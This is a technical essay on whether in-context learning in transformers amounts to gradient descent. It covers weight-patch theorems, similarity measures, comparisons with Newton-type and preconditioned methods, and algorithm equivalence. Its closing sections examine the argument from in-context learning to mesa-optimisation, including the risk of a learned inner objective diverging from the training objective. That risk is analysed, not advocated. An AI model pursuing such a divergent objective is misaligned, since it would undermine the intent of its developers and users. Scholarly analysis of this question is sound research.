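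A fixed rule can also give each query its own correction. Woo, Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples*, fit an affine map (a matrix plus a constant) for each layer. Each map takes the attention output without the examples and estimates the change the examples would have caused. On 12 classification benchmarks, this method performed about as well as putting the examples in the prompt.

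Better patches of this sort would save computation, but they wouldn't show that the model uses gradient descent to get from the examples to its answer.

### Any sequence of weights is gradient descent on something

Dherin and colleagues connect their patches with gradient descent. When the context is added one token at a time, the theorem gives a sequence of matrices $W_0, W_1, \dots, W_n$, where $W_i$ has the effect of the first $i$ tokens. They show that each change from $W_i$ to $W_{i+1}$ is a gradient step with learning rate $1/\lVert a\rVert^2$, on a loss that is linear in $W$ and changes with every token. Goldwaser and colleagues derive a similar result for their own patches.

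There is a simple argument that this result is trivial:

1. For every initial part of the context, some weight matrix has the same effect on the query. This is the theorem, applied repeatedly.
2. Each matrix in the sequence differs from the one before by some matrix $G_i=W_{i+1}-W_i$.
3. The loss $L_i(W)=-\operatorname{tr}(G_i^\top W)/h$ has the gradient $-G_i/h$ everywhere, so one gradient step at learning rate $h$ adds exactly $G_i$.
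4. The sequence is therefore gradient descent on the losses $L_0, L_1, \dots$, and so is every other sequence of matrices.
5. A description that is true of every possible sequence says nothing about the one that occurred.

A single weight that takes the values $0, 5, -3$ can be described as following gradient descent with a learning rate of $1$. The loss $-5w$ has slope $-5$, so the first step adds $5$. The loss $8w$ has slope $8$, so the second step subtracts $8$. We worked out each loss from the step it was supposed to explain, and we could do the same for three numbers chosen at random. Neither loss has a minimum, and if the right answer were $5$, the second step would move the weight away from it and still count as descent.

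Skianis and Likas provide a less artificial case. They had frontier language models, including Claude Fable 5.1, edit the small Qwen model's weights directly. In most runs, the editor measured the shift that the examples cause and wrote it into the weights. Edits by Fable 5.1 reached 88.5 per cent accuracy in the runs it finished. The editors were not allowed to use gradients, but by steps 2 to 4, each edit that writes in such a shift is still a gradient step on a linear loss.

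Steps 1 to 3 follow from the theorem and algebra, and Dherin and colleagues explicitly concede step 4. One objection to step 5 is that the label would become informative again if it came with a restriction on the losses. Requiring a single fixed loss is not enough, because $1.3w^2-5w$ has slope $-5$ at $0$ and slope $8$ at $5$, and so also produces $0, 5, -3$. (A fixed loss does exclude sequences that leave the same weight in two different directions.) The squared loss on the examples in the prompt is far more restrictive. For the examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$, taken one at a time from $w=0$ at a rate of $0.1$, it allows only the sequence $0, 0.2, 0.92$. So nearly all the content of "gradient descent" is in the choice of loss, which the general theorem leaves open.

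### The reply from Dherin and colleagues

They reply that the gradient is interesting because of its particular form. It measures how much the next token changes the attention output, so a token that doesn't change the output produces no update. This is true, but it follows from the definition of the patch and holds for any layer that takes a context, so we can't use it to distinguish a network that learns from one that doesn't.

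They have a better argument in the case of linear attention, where for suitable weights the gradient turns into that of least squares. They replace the MLP with one linear layer, whose weights are $(w_0,-1)$. Each example has the value $(x_i,y_i)$ and the key $-\eta x_i$, and the query vector is $x$. Take the examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$, the query $3$, $w_0=0$ and $\eta=0.05$. Without the context, the attention output is $(3,0)$ and the layer predicts $0$. With it, the attention output is

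$$(3,0)-0.15\,(1,2)-0.3\,(2,4)=(2.25,\,-1.5),$$

and the layer predicts $1.5$. The theorem's patch changes the layer's weights from $(0,-1)$ to $(0.5,-1)$. The new first weight, $0.5$, is exactly the $w$ that one gradient step produces on these data.

With more input dimensions, the patch may contain only part of the gradient step. If the gradient step changes $w$ by $(1,1)$, the patch for the query $(1,0)$ contains only the change $(1,0)$, and the patch for $(0,1)$ contains only $(0,1)$. Each patch is the component of the gradient step along its own query. The rest of the step is orthogonal to the query and doesn't affect its prediction, so the predictions are still exactly right.

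But the least-squares loss came from the choice of attention weights. If we reverse the sign of the keys, the attention output becomes $(3.75, 1.5)$ and the prediction becomes $-1.5$. The patch now moves the first weight to $-0.5$, which is a step *up* the squared loss. The theorem still applies, and the step is still descent on some linear loss. Dherin and colleagues present their example as an existence proof that a network with the right weights can implement gradient descent. Whether training finds such weights depends on the network. Von Oswald and colleagues answered this question for one linear layer by inspecting it.

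The third part of the reply is an experiment in which Dherin and colleagues took a transformer pretrained on linear regression and calculated its implicit updates for contexts of increasing length. They also fine-tuned the MLP weights on the same examples by stochastic gradient descent. The test loss fell in much the same way under both, and the implicit updates stayed closely aligned with the fine-tuning gradients. Unlike the algebra, this result is evidence, because it could have turned out otherwise. But it comes from a network trained for regression, and two changes that both improve the same predictions might well resemble each other however they came about.

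In a related comparison, Dherin and colleagues replaced attention with a recurrent layer of similar size. The theorem held equally well, but the successive updates did not stabilise as the context grew, whereas with attention they shrank smoothly towards zero. So although both networks have such patches, how the patches change can reveal a difference between them.

### Similarity scores in trained and untrained models

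For language models, the evidence that in-context learning resembles fine-tuning comes mainly from Dai and colleagues. They tested two GPT models on six text-classification tasks, with up to 32 examples per task. For comparison, they fine-tuned only the matrices that produce keys and values, for one pass over the same examples in the same order and format.

They then listed four properties that the two procedures share: both perform gradient descent, get their information from the same examples, take those examples in the same causal order, and act on attention. The Alignment Forum post *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* rightly objects that these are "tautologies, not novel results". The first property restates the label "meta-gradient", and the other three hold because the experimenters set up the fine-tuning that way. Matching the procedures like this makes the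 comparison fair, but the matched properties can't then count as findings.

The measurements, by contrast, could have gone against the hypothesis. In-context learning gave the right answer on 86 per cent of the cases that fine-tuning had corrected in the smaller model, and on 89 per cent in the larger. These figures are less impressive given how accurate in-context learning was overall. On one set of film reviews, the smaller model got 70.5 per cent right with no examples, 73.9 per cent after fine-tuning and 92.7 per cent with examples in the prompt. With accuracy that high, in-context learning would probably give the right answer on most of the cases that fine-tuning corrected, even if the two worked differently.

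Dai and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the change that the prompt caused in each layer's attention output and the change that fine-tuning caused. It averaged 0.186 and 0.225 for the two models, compared with about zero for random changes. Fine-tuning also made the attention among the query's tokens more similar to that under in-context learning. In the smaller model, the average cosine rose from 0.338 to 0.442. The Forum post points out that random changes are too easy a comparison, because they normally make a model worse, whereas the prompt and fine-tuning both make it better. It also notes that the highest attention similarity on any task was only 0.687. That score was the same before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning had not increased the similarity on that task.

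As further support, Dai and colleagues added a running average of past values to attention, by analogy with momentum, which speeds up gradient descent by averaging over past gradients. A small model's average accuracy on six tasks rose from 51.9 to 54.7 per cent. But the running average also gives recent tokens more influence, which they say was already known to help language models, so the gain hardly depends on the analogy.

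Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the internal comparisons on the smaller model and found a fault in the first one. Dai and colleagues had scaled every attention output to length one *before* subtracting. Let $z$ be the output without examples, and add to it two unrelated random vectors $r$ and $r'$, each $\sqrt3$ times as long as $z$. In a space of many dimensions, all three are nearly at right angles, so both sums are twice as long as $z$. After scaling and subtracting, the two changes are

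$$\frac{r-z}{2\lVert z\rVert}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{r'-z}{2\lVert z\rVert}.$$

The two changes have $-z$ in common, so their cosine is $1/4$, higher than either of the averages that Dai and colleagues reported. Without the scaling, the changes would be $r$ and $r'$, and their cosine would be about zero. When Deutch and colleagues dropped the scaling, the average for the real model fell from 0.187 to 0.102. They also corrected the attention measure to compare the changes in attention instead of the attention itself, most of which is the same with or without learning.

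They then ran the same measurements on models with random weights. These models can't learn in context, so any similarity they show does not come from a learned algorithm. The table gives averages over the five tasks for which they report this comparison.

| Model | Similarity of changes in attention output | Similarity of changes in attention |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Random, apart from trained embeddings and normalisation | 0.12 | 0.10 |
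| Random | 0.09 | 0.15 |

On attention outputs, trained models do the same as untrained ones or slightly worse, so this measure doesn't support Dai and colleagues' conclusion. Deutch and colleagues describe the untrained models as at least as good overall, which slightly overstates the results in the second column, where the trained model is ahead on average but not on every task.

They also identified a reason why a forward pass is unlikely to imitate ordinary fine-tuning. During in-context learning, a layer's computation depends only on the layers before it, whereas in fine-tuning the change to a layer's weights depends on a gradient that comes back from later layers. Deutch and colleagues call the first property *layer causality* and designed a version of gradient descent that has it. Their method applies the model's final output step to each layer in turn, as if that layer were the last,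 computes the error of the resulting prediction, and uses that error to update only that layer.

On five of the six tasks, this variant scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning on both corrected measures of similarity to in-context learning. It scored lower on both for the sixth task, classifying news articles by topic. Averaged over the six tasks, similarity rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention, but fell from 0.435 to 0.283 on the original, uncorrected attention measure. These results concern descent on the language model's own weights, not on an inner parameter. Deutch and colleagues caution that the variant's gradients were much larger than those of ordinary fine-tuning, which may account for some of the improvement, and that the scores remain low. A cosine of 0.167 corresponds to an angle of about 80 degrees, where 90 would mean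 no similarity.

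## Telling gradient descent from rival algorithms

A similarity score, high or low, means little without the same score for other procedures. In linear regression the rival algorithms are hard to tell apart because they all approach the least-squares solution, and some of them produce the same intermediate weights.

One such rival is *Iterative Newton*. Least squares needs the inverse of $S=X^\top X$, and this method starts from a rough guess $M_0$ at the inverse and improves it:

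$$M_{k+1}=2M_k-M_kSM_k,\qquad w_k=M_kX^\top y .$$

For the examples $(1,1)$ and $(2,4)$, $S=5$ and $X^\top y=9$. The table compares Newton's method, started from $M_0=0.05$, with gradient descent at $\eta=0.1$.

| Newton iterations | Gradient steps | Weight in both | Prediction for query 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 1.35 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.79 | 2.36 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.23 | 3.69 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.62 | 4.86 |
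| 4 | 16 | 1.78 | 5.35 |

A gradient step multiplies the remaining error by a fixed factor, here $0.75$, whereas a Newton iteration squares the factor accumulated so far. With this kind of starting guess, $k$ Newton iterations therefore give exactly the same weights as $2^k$ gradient steps in any number of dimensions. The two methods reach the same final answer but differ in the number of steps they need, which matters for a transformer because its depth limits how many steps it can take one after another.

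### Depth and noise

Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on noiseless problems and compared their predictions with those of several algorithms on contexts with fewer examples than dimensions. One-layer networks most closely matched a single gradient step, networks with two to four layers matched ridge regression, and networks with eight or more matched least squares. Even the gradient step's predictions, however, were far from those of the one-layer networks.

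The networks may not be switching between three algorithms as they get deeper. The candidates included gradient descent only as one step on the whole context or as one pass with a single update per example. Several steps from zero behave much like ridge regression, because both stop short of the least-squares solution. In the table, four steps give a weight of $1.23$, and so does ridge regression with $\lambda\approx2.3$. A three-layer network that ran three gradient steps might therefore have looked like ridge regression.

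Different inputs would distinguish gradient descent from ridge regression. If both inputs double while the outputs stay the same, least squares gives $0.9$. Gradient descent at the same learning rate now reaches this value in one step, but ridge regression with $\lambda\approx2.3$ gives only $0.81$.

Akyürek and colleagues also added noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the outputs and drew the true weights with variance $\tau^2$. The Bayes predictor, which has the lowest expected squared error, is then ridge regression with $\lambda=\sigma^2/\tau^2$. This value of $\lambda$ also best fitted the network's predictions at every noise level they tried.

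This precise match reveals little about the steps inside the network. Training lowers the squared error, and the Bayes predictor has the lowest squared error possible, so any sufficiently large and well-trained network should approach it. The shortfalls of the small networks are more informative, because they depend on which steps a network can fit into a few layers.

### Counting layers against steps

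Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer on problems in 20 dimensions with up to 40 examples. To get a prediction from each layer, they froze the network and trained a new linear readout on that layer's activations at the query. For each layer, they then looked for the number of iterations of each method that best reproduced the pattern of errors in its predictions.

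Between layers 3 and 9, each layer added about three Newton iterations. By the rule in the table, three iterations multiply the equivalent number of gradient steps by eight. Some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. The last few layers added little because the predictions had nearly converged to least squares.

The gap widens when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose the loss has curvature $1$ in one direction and $0.01$ in another. Gradient descent with a learning rate of $1$ solves the steep direction in one step, but each step removes only 1 per cent of the remaining error in the shallow one. Reducing that error to a thousandth of its initial size takes gradient descent 688 steps and Newton's method ten iterations. Fu and colleagues repeated their experiment with inputs that had variance 100 in ten directions and variance 1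 in ten others. The transformer still matched about 21 Newton iterations, as it had on ordinary data, while gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps.

They chose the steep directions separately for each prompt, so no fixed preconditioning matrix would work for all prompts. If the directions were always the same, training could store a suitable matrix in the model weights.

This is strong evidence against plain gradient descent with one step per layer, but it does not single out Newton's method. BFGS, another method that uses curvature, also advanced in proportion to the layers, and Fu and colleagues claim only that transformers approximate "some second-order method", meaning one that uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. Conjugate gradients and a limited-memory version of BFGS were slower than the transformer.

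Their measurements can also support gradient descent. They trained an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, in the same way. Its predictions did not improve from layer to layer, and it fitted recent examples better than early ones, as online gradient descent does.

Fu and colleagues also proved that a transformer can run $k$ Newton iterations in $k+8$ layers, but the trained network can't be following that construction. With 12 layers, the construction completes four iterations, far fewer than 21. Its middle layers also use only the inputs, and it brings in the outputs only in the last five layers. But in the trained network, a linear readout at the query gave good predictions in the middle layers, so information from the outputs must have reached the query by then. These results would better fit a procedure that improves a prediction at every layer, as gradient descent does, but at the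 speed of Newton's method.

### Gradient descent that also changes the inputs

Von Oswald and colleagues had already described a procedure of this kind. Their deeper linear networks did better than the same number of plain gradient steps, and they found that a variant called GD++ explained the difference. Besides taking a gradient step, it changes every input:

$$x_j\leftarrow(I-\gamma S)\,x_j .$$

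Here $\gamma$ is a tuned number. The change shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most, which brings the curvatures closer together for the next gradient step. With curvatures of $1$ and $0.01$ and $\gamma=\frac13$, the ratio between them falls from 100 to about 45 in one layer. If $\gamma$ and the learning rate grow to compensate for the shrinking inputs, the ratio is close to 1 after seven layers. Nine such layers reduce the error in the shallow direction to less than a thousandth, which took plain gradient descent 688 steps.

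GD++ is therefore a second-order method despite its name. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (Vladymyrov et al., 2024) reports that GD++, a variant of gradient descent, can imitate Iterative Newton because it approximates the inverse without computing it explicitly. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this finding and count it as support for their own claim, but defenders of gradient descent could count it as support for theirs, so much of the disagreement is about what to call the procedure.

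The evidence for GD++ is strongest in the simplest networks. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a network that applied one layer twice, and they could match it with a single $\gamma$. Averaging its weights with those of the construction left the loss unchanged. For a network with five different layers, they had to tune a learning rate and a $\gamma$ for each layer, ten numbers in all. The predictions then aligned almost perfectly, but averaging the weights raised the loss, so the evidence that the internal steps match is weaker for this network.

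Ten tuned numbers are few compared with the 1,210 that determine the layer outputs of a five-layer network with one head per layer and tokens of 11 entries (two $11\times11$ matrix products per layer). A description with ten numbers that predicts the answers to thousands of new problems has captured something real about the network.

Ahn and colleagues went further and derived the preconditioner in advance. Suppose the inputs have variances $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ along their main directions, the true weights have equal variance in every direction and each context has $N$ examples. For one linear attention layer, the best preconditioner multiplies the gradient in direction $i$ by

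$$\frac{1}{\frac{N+1}{N}\lambda_i+\frac1N\sum_k\lambda_k},$$

apart from the layer's freedom to rescale its matrices. With variances of $1$ and $0.01$, it stretches the shallow direction 18 times as much as the steep one if there are 20 examples, and 91 times as much if there are 1,000. The ideal ratio for unlimited data is 100. With few examples the layer should correct less, because the sample gives a poor picture of the variances. Nobody has to fit a number to the network to get these predictions.

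Ahn and colleagues tested a related prediction on three-layer networks in five dimensions. In all three layers, training brought the preconditioner close to a multiple of the inverse covariance matrix of the inputs rather than a multiple of the identity matrix, so the networks were not doing plain gradient descent. However, the researchers had fixed many of the weights so that any outcome would be some form of preconditioned gradient descent. The experiment could therefore have refuted their prediction about the preconditioner, but not the general description. When they relaxed the restriction, the trained networks also changed their inputs as GD++ does.

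### Division by layer normalisation

A network can also reach the least-squares solution without repeated steps. For a line with an intercept, the slope is $C/V$, where $C$ is the covariance of the inputs and outputs and $V$ is the variance of the inputs. Attention can compute $C$ and $V$ by multiplying and adding. The division is harder, and gradient descent replaces it with many small corrections.

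Hagiwara's design leaves the division to layer normalisation, which divides a vector by its spread. For the examples $(1,1)$ and $(2,4)$, $V=0.25$ and $C=0.75$. Suppose a layer produces the vector

$$(0.25,\;0.00075,\;-0.00075,\;-0.25).$$

The large entries set the spread, which is $V/\sqrt2$. Normalising therefore turns the second entry into $0.00424$, which is the slope, $3$, times a known constant. Two layers of linear attention are enough for the whole calculation. An earlier version, in Hagiwara's *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), worked only approximately and needed many examples because the query got mixed into the averages, which the later version prevents by masking the query.

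Only two of Hagiwara's ten trained networks showed clear signs of dividing in this way. For the most accurate run, regressing the outputs on ten candidate terms gave coefficients of almost exactly $1$, $1$ and $-1$ for the three terms of the least-squares formula and almost zero for the rest. This confirms that the network had learned the function it was trained on, but the only evidence about *how* it divided comes from the normalisation step.

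Accuracy can't distinguish gradient descent from its rivals here. The best network had an average squared error of $0.000058$, and four gradient steps on the slope, at the best learning rate, gave $0.000061$. Hagiwara suggests that two layers are too few for four steps, which is plausible but assumes that each layer can do only about one step.

Changing the inputs would be a better test. Suppose gradient descent has a learning rate tuned for $V=1$, so that each step multiplies the error in the slope by $1-V$. Four steps reduce the error to a ten-thousandth of its size if $V=1.1$, but multiply it by 81 if $V=4$. Dividing by $V$ works in both cases. Hagiwara drew all the inputs from one standard normal distribution. With 50 examples, this keeps $V$ near 1, so both explanations predict much the same results.

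### Coefficients outside the training range

Some failures are evidence against all of these procedures. *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* trained more than 30 small transformers on functions $f(x)=ax+b$. In one set of tests, the inputs kept their standard normal distribution while the spread $\sigma$ of $a$ and $b$ rose from 1, its training value, to 10. The table gives average squared errors.

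| Predictor | $\sigma=1$ | $\sigma=3$ | $\sigma=5$ | $\sigma=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 12 layers | 0.0 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 73.5 |
| Transformer, 18 layers | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 64.6 |
| Average of three nearest neighbours | 0.03 | 0.27 | 1.09 | 4.01 |
| Always zero | 2.19 | 19.22 | 52.23 | 199.31 |

This test is unusually powerful because, under many of the rival algorithms, making all the outputs in the context ten times as large makes the prediction ten times as large. This is true of least squares, ridge regression, gradient descent from zero (with or without a preconditioner), Iterative Newton, GD++ and nearest neighbours. For any such rule, raising $\sigma$ from 1 to 10 should raise the squared error about a hundredfold. The transformers' errors at $\sigma=1$ round to zero, so they are below $0.05$ and should stay below about $5$ at $\sigma=10$, but they reached 73.5 and 64.6.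 The nearest-neighbour rule's error did rise about a hundredfold.

The paper's conclusion that the networks never used linear regression goes too far. Up to $\sigma=3$, the errors are small enough to be consistent with any of these rules, and the networks' boundary values may account for the larger errors. One network was trained on inputs and coefficients between $-5$ and $5$, for which $f(x)$ can't exceed 30. When tested on $9x$, it followed the function up to about 30 and then gave a nearly constant answer. A network running gradient descent could fail in the same way if its parts worked only over a limited range. The results do refute the claim that these networks run one of the standard algorithms on whatever numbers they receive.

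The paper's own proposal, that the networks combine stored relationships from similar sequences seen in training, remains a conjecture. The paper also compares the networks with an average of the three nearest neighbours and rejects that explanation too. In its experiments, training on a wider range extended the boundary values but made the networks less precise on small numbers.

A model's failure can also be evidence that it uses gradient descent if gradient descent fails in the same way. In von Oswald and colleagues' test of a single linear layer, both failed on large inputs.

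### Pretrained language models

In language models the candidate algorithms are vaguer, because nobody knows which features an inner model would use or what its loss would be. Shen and colleagues tested a property that any version of full-batch gradient descent must have. It averages the gradient over all the examples, so their order can't matter. They gave LLaMA-7B eight examples of news classification in ten orders and measured how much the output probabilities varied. Order affected in-context learning more than it affected fine-tuning with stochastic gradient descent or Adam, both of which can depend on order.

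This rules out an exact match with full-batch gradient descent, on the model weights or on an inner parameter. But least squares, ridge regression, Iterative Newton and nearest neighbours don't depend on the order of the examples either, so the argument gives no reason to prefer one of them. An approximate version of any of these algorithms could still match if it gives some positions in the prompt more influence than others.

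Their comparison of outputs is weaker evidence. They fine-tuned the model on up to eight examples and counted how many of its ten most probable next tokens matched those it gave with the same examples in its prompt. The overlap was consistently lower than between two prompts with the examples in different orders. However, most pairs of *fine-tuned* models, trained at different learning rates or for different times, also had little overlap with each other, so low overlap can't show that in-context learning isn't gradient descent.

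Shen and colleagues also objected that von Oswald and colleagues' construction needs matrices that are almost entirely zeros, which LLaMA's are not. But the zeros depend on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the token vectors and adjusting the matrices to match would fill in the zeros without changing what the layer computes. A better objection is that the construction builds the factor $\eta/N$ into the model weights, although the number of examples $N$ varies from prompt to prompt.

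The recent paper *The Alchemy of Thought* compared three language models with nearest neighbours, a rival to gradient descent, and with logistic regression, a simple classifier usually trained by gradient methods. It gave the language models up to 30 examples for each of six text-classification tasks, always choosing the examples most similar to the text being classified. On average, the language models' answers agreed slightly more with those of nearest neighbours than with those of logistic regression.

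Because the prompt already contained only the nearest examples, the nearest-neighbour rule simply chose the most common label in the prompt. A model slightly biased toward frequent labels would match that rule's predictions, whatever else it did. The logistic regression used features from a separate network, so the predictions of a language model that ran gradient descent on its own features might well differ from the regression's. The small difference in agreement therefore isn't much evidence for either mechanism.

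The same study found that the language models' resemblance to both classifiers depended on how relevant the examples were. With 20 examples of news classification, all the methods were 88 or 89 per cent accurate. On film reviews, both classifiers reached 73 per cent and the language models 92 or 93, probably because the models had already learned to recognise a favourable review. Where a model draws mainly on its training, asking which algorithm it runs on the examples may be the wrong question.

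The paper also describes evidence for gradient descent from Zhou and colleagues (2025), who found that rare examples influence language models more than common ones. This would be expected if the size of an update depends on the size of the error, but a Bayesian learner also changes its predictions more after a surprising example. Skianis and Likas's trained weight patches are evidence against gradient descent, because a change of wording reduced their performance much more than it reduced performance with examples in the prompt.

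### When two algorithms are the same

These comparisons assume that there is a fact about whether two procedures are the same algorithm. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2009), in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?*, argue that there is no general fact of this kind. They contend that no equivalence relation lets us define an algorithm as a class of equivalent programs, since judgements about sameness differ between people and depend on what someone wants to know.

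In linear regression, gradient descent is hard to separate from other algorithms. Most people would still call it gradient descent if the learning rate changed from step to step. Many would also allow a different rate for each direction, which is a preconditioner, and then a preconditioner that depends on the inputs. But one gradient step from zero with the preconditioner $N(X^\top X)^{-1}$ gives exactly the least-squares solution, so these seemingly minor changes lead from an iterative method to a closed-form solution. Since equivalence is transitive, either one of these changes makes a new algorithm or gradient descent and least squares are the same algorithm.

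The narrower question of whether two optimisation methods are equivalent can have a definite answer. Zhao, Lessard and Udell (2021), in *An Automatic System to Detect Equivalence between Iterative Algorithms*, treat an optimisation method as a procedure that queries a function for information, such as its gradient at some point. Under their main definition, two methods are equivalent if, from suitable starting values, they make the same sequence of queries, regardless of what they store between them.

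By this standard, the weight, target and kernel forms of gradient descent are one algorithm, because they all work from the same errors in the same order. This gives a principled reason to call a network's computation gradient descent even if it never stores a weight vector. The standard is deliberately too coarse to test the storage claim, because it groups together three forms that respond differently when someone overwrites what they store. Iterative Newton is a different algorithm because it matches gradient descent after one, two, four and eight steps but never computes the errors after three, five, six or seven.

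An intervention could detect such a difference even when the predictions match. In the opening table, two Newton iterations and four gradient steps both predict $3.69$. Suppose an experimenter raises the second example's target by $1$ halfway through. In gradient descent, only the last two steps use the new target, and the prediction becomes $4.22$. In Fu and colleagues' construction, the calculation has not yet used the target, so changing it has the same effect as changing it in the prompt, and the prediction becomes $4.51$.

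### What a free preconditioner leaves to test

Whether "preconditioned gradient descent" is a testable description depends on who chooses the preconditioner and when. If a new matrix is allowed for each prompt, a single step can reach almost any weight vector. For the examples $(1,1)$ and $(2,4)$, the gradient at zero is $-4.5$. Multiplying the negative gradient by $0.1$ gives the ordinary gradient step, by $\frac13$ gives the ridge solution with $\lambda=1$, and by $0.4$ gives the least-squares solution. In more dimensions, for any nonzero gradient and any weight vector, there is a matrix that maps the first to the second. Requiring the matrix to be positive definite, as is normal in optimisation, excludes only steps along which the loss doesn't initially decrease.

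The description becomes informative again if the preconditioner has to stay the same across datasets. A factor of $0.4$ matches least squares in the example above, but if the inputs and outputs all double, the same factor gives a weight of $7.2$, while least squares still gives $1.8$.

| What may vary | What could refute the description |
|---|---|
| One learning rate for all prompts | Correct answers on inputs for which that rate is much too large |
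| One matrix for all prompts | Equally fast progress when the steep directions change from prompt to prompt |
| A learning rate and $\gamma$ for each layer, fixed for all prompts | Tuned values that don't carry over to new prompts |
| Any positive definite matrix for each prompt | Only a step that doesn't initially lower the loss |

The results for small linear networks are in the informative part of this table. Ahn and colleagues derived the matrix before training, and the ten numbers for von Oswald and colleagues' five-layer network worked on new problems. If each layer takes one step, Fu and colleagues' data rule out both a single learning rate and a single fixed matrix for their transformer. The transformer could still be using a preconditioner that adapts to the prompt, but that claim needs an account of how it computes the preconditioner, such as GD++. Without one, "gradient descent"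 means only that the predictions improve from layer to layer, and Fu and colleagues found that they improve about as fast as Newton's method does.

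## What follows for the claim that a model runs an optimiser internally

Gradient descent is the standard example of an optimisation method, so a language model that learns from its prompt by gradient descent would seem to contain an optimiser. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term *mesa-optimiser* for such a model, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". Training is the *base optimiser*, which selects a model for its score on a *base objective*. The objective that the model itself optimises is its *mesa-objective*.

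The name comes from a worry about safety. Training measures only how well the model does on the training data, so the model's own objective needs to agree with the training objective only there. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. It might learn to seek doors or to seek red things. In a maze with blue doors, an agent that seeks red things would skilfully head for those instead of the doors.

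Some writers treat in-context learning as support for the idea that a model runs an optimiser internally. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing AI systems, cites studies of in-context learning among the papers that developed the mesa-optimisation hypothesis. It also describes mesa-optimisers as pursuing objectives that diverge from the training goal, whereas Hubinger and colleagues leave open whether they do.

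### A definition about internal structure

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through a space of options, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". They say this is a property of the system's internal structure, not its input-output behaviour, so the definition is mechanistic. The designer of a bottle cap searched for a way to keep water in a bottle, but the cap itself runs no search, so it isn't an optimiser.

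*Risks from Learned Optimization* distinguishes a system's *behavioural objective*, which an observer would infer from what the system does, from its *mesa-objective*, which the system uses in its search. Every system has a behavioural objective. Even a bottle cap perfectly meets the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, though knowing this doesn't help predict its behaviour. A system that doesn't search has no mesa-objective.

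Hubinger and colleagues count ordinary learning algorithms as optimisers because these search through possible parameters and improve them. So their definition of an optimiser doesn't exclude a network just because it fits a weight vector instead of choosing a plan. But they describe the mesa-objective as the criterion for selecting between possible *outputs*, whereas the squared loss on a prompt's examples scores a weight vector, from which the output then follows.

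In more recent teaching material, *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains the term "mesa-optimiser" through planning. It describes a model that optimises by itself, for example by searching for a good answer, instead of memorising a good output for each situation. It adds that this can happen in next-word prediction too.

### The argument in four steps

The inference from in-context learning to mesa-optimisation goes like this:

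1. The model learns in context by gradient descent.
2. Gradient descent minimises a loss over a parameter.
3. Anything that does so searches a space of options, guided by an objective that it represents.
4. So the model is a mesa-optimiser.

The argument works only if "gradient descent" means the same thing throughout. Step 1 could mean any of the four claims about gradient descent, and on three of those readings a simple device can make it true without searching for anything.

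| What step 1 claims | A case in which it is true | Does that case involve search? |
|---|---|---|
| As-if | A lookup table of gradient descent's answers | No, it only retrieves them |
| Equivalence | A network with random weights, rewritten with weight patches | No, the losses come from the rewriting |
| Storage | A lookup table of weight vectors, which a device multiplies by the query | No, it retrieves the vector |
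| Implementation | A trained layer of linear attention | This depends on what counts as search |

Like the bottle cap, the lookup tables are the product of optimisation that has already finished. The losses in the equivalence case are constructed to fit each weight change, so they can't show which objective, if any, the network uses.

Step 2 also needs a small correction, because one step of gradient descent reduces the loss, if the learning rate is suitable, but seldom minimises it. For the examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$, a step from $w=0$ at a rate of $0.1$ lowers the loss from $5$ to about $2.8$, while the minimum is $0$. The argument does not need the word "minimises", so the dispute is about step 3.

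### Whether a gradient step is a search

A layer that works by updating targets computes the residuals, here $2$ and $4$, and changes them to $1.5$ and $3$. It never computes the loss, so neither $5$ nor $2.8$ appears anywhere in the network. It also doesn't compare two weight vectors or check whether the step reduced the loss.

This affects what the layer does. Multiplying both inputs by ten gives the examples $(10,2)$ and $(20,4)$, for which the best weight is $0.2$. The same gradient step now moves $w$ from $0$ to $5$, and the loss rises from $5$ to $2{,}880$. A crude search that tried the weights $0$, $1$, $2$ and $3$ and kept the one with the lowest loss would stay at $0$. It would learn nothing, but the loss would not rise. The single linear layer that von Oswald and colleagues trained on regression failed on large inputs just as gradient descent does, so it evidently doesn't choose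 between weights by comparing their losses.

A defender of step 3 can reply that ordinary training doesn't compare candidates either. The program that trains a language model needs the gradient of the loss, and it normally reports the loss itself only so that people can monitor training. If training is an optimiser, as Hubinger and colleagues say, then the lack of a loss value can't disqualify the layer. This seems right, but it is a stretch to call what a single layer does a search, because the layer takes one step from a fixed starting point, whereas training takes many thousands of steps, each starting where the last one ended.

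There is a worse problem for the single layer, which is that nobody can say what its objective is. At $w=0$, the squared loss has the gradient $-\frac1N\sum_i y_i x_i$. So does the loss

$$-\frac1N\sum_i y_i\,(w\,x_i),$$

which rewards predictions for being large and having the right sign, and which has no minimum. One step from zero is therefore the same for both. A second step would distinguish them, because the squared loss leads to a prediction of $2.625$ for the query $3$ and the other loss leads to $3$. A network with one layer never takes that second step. If it has a mesa-objective, there is no fact about which of these it is.

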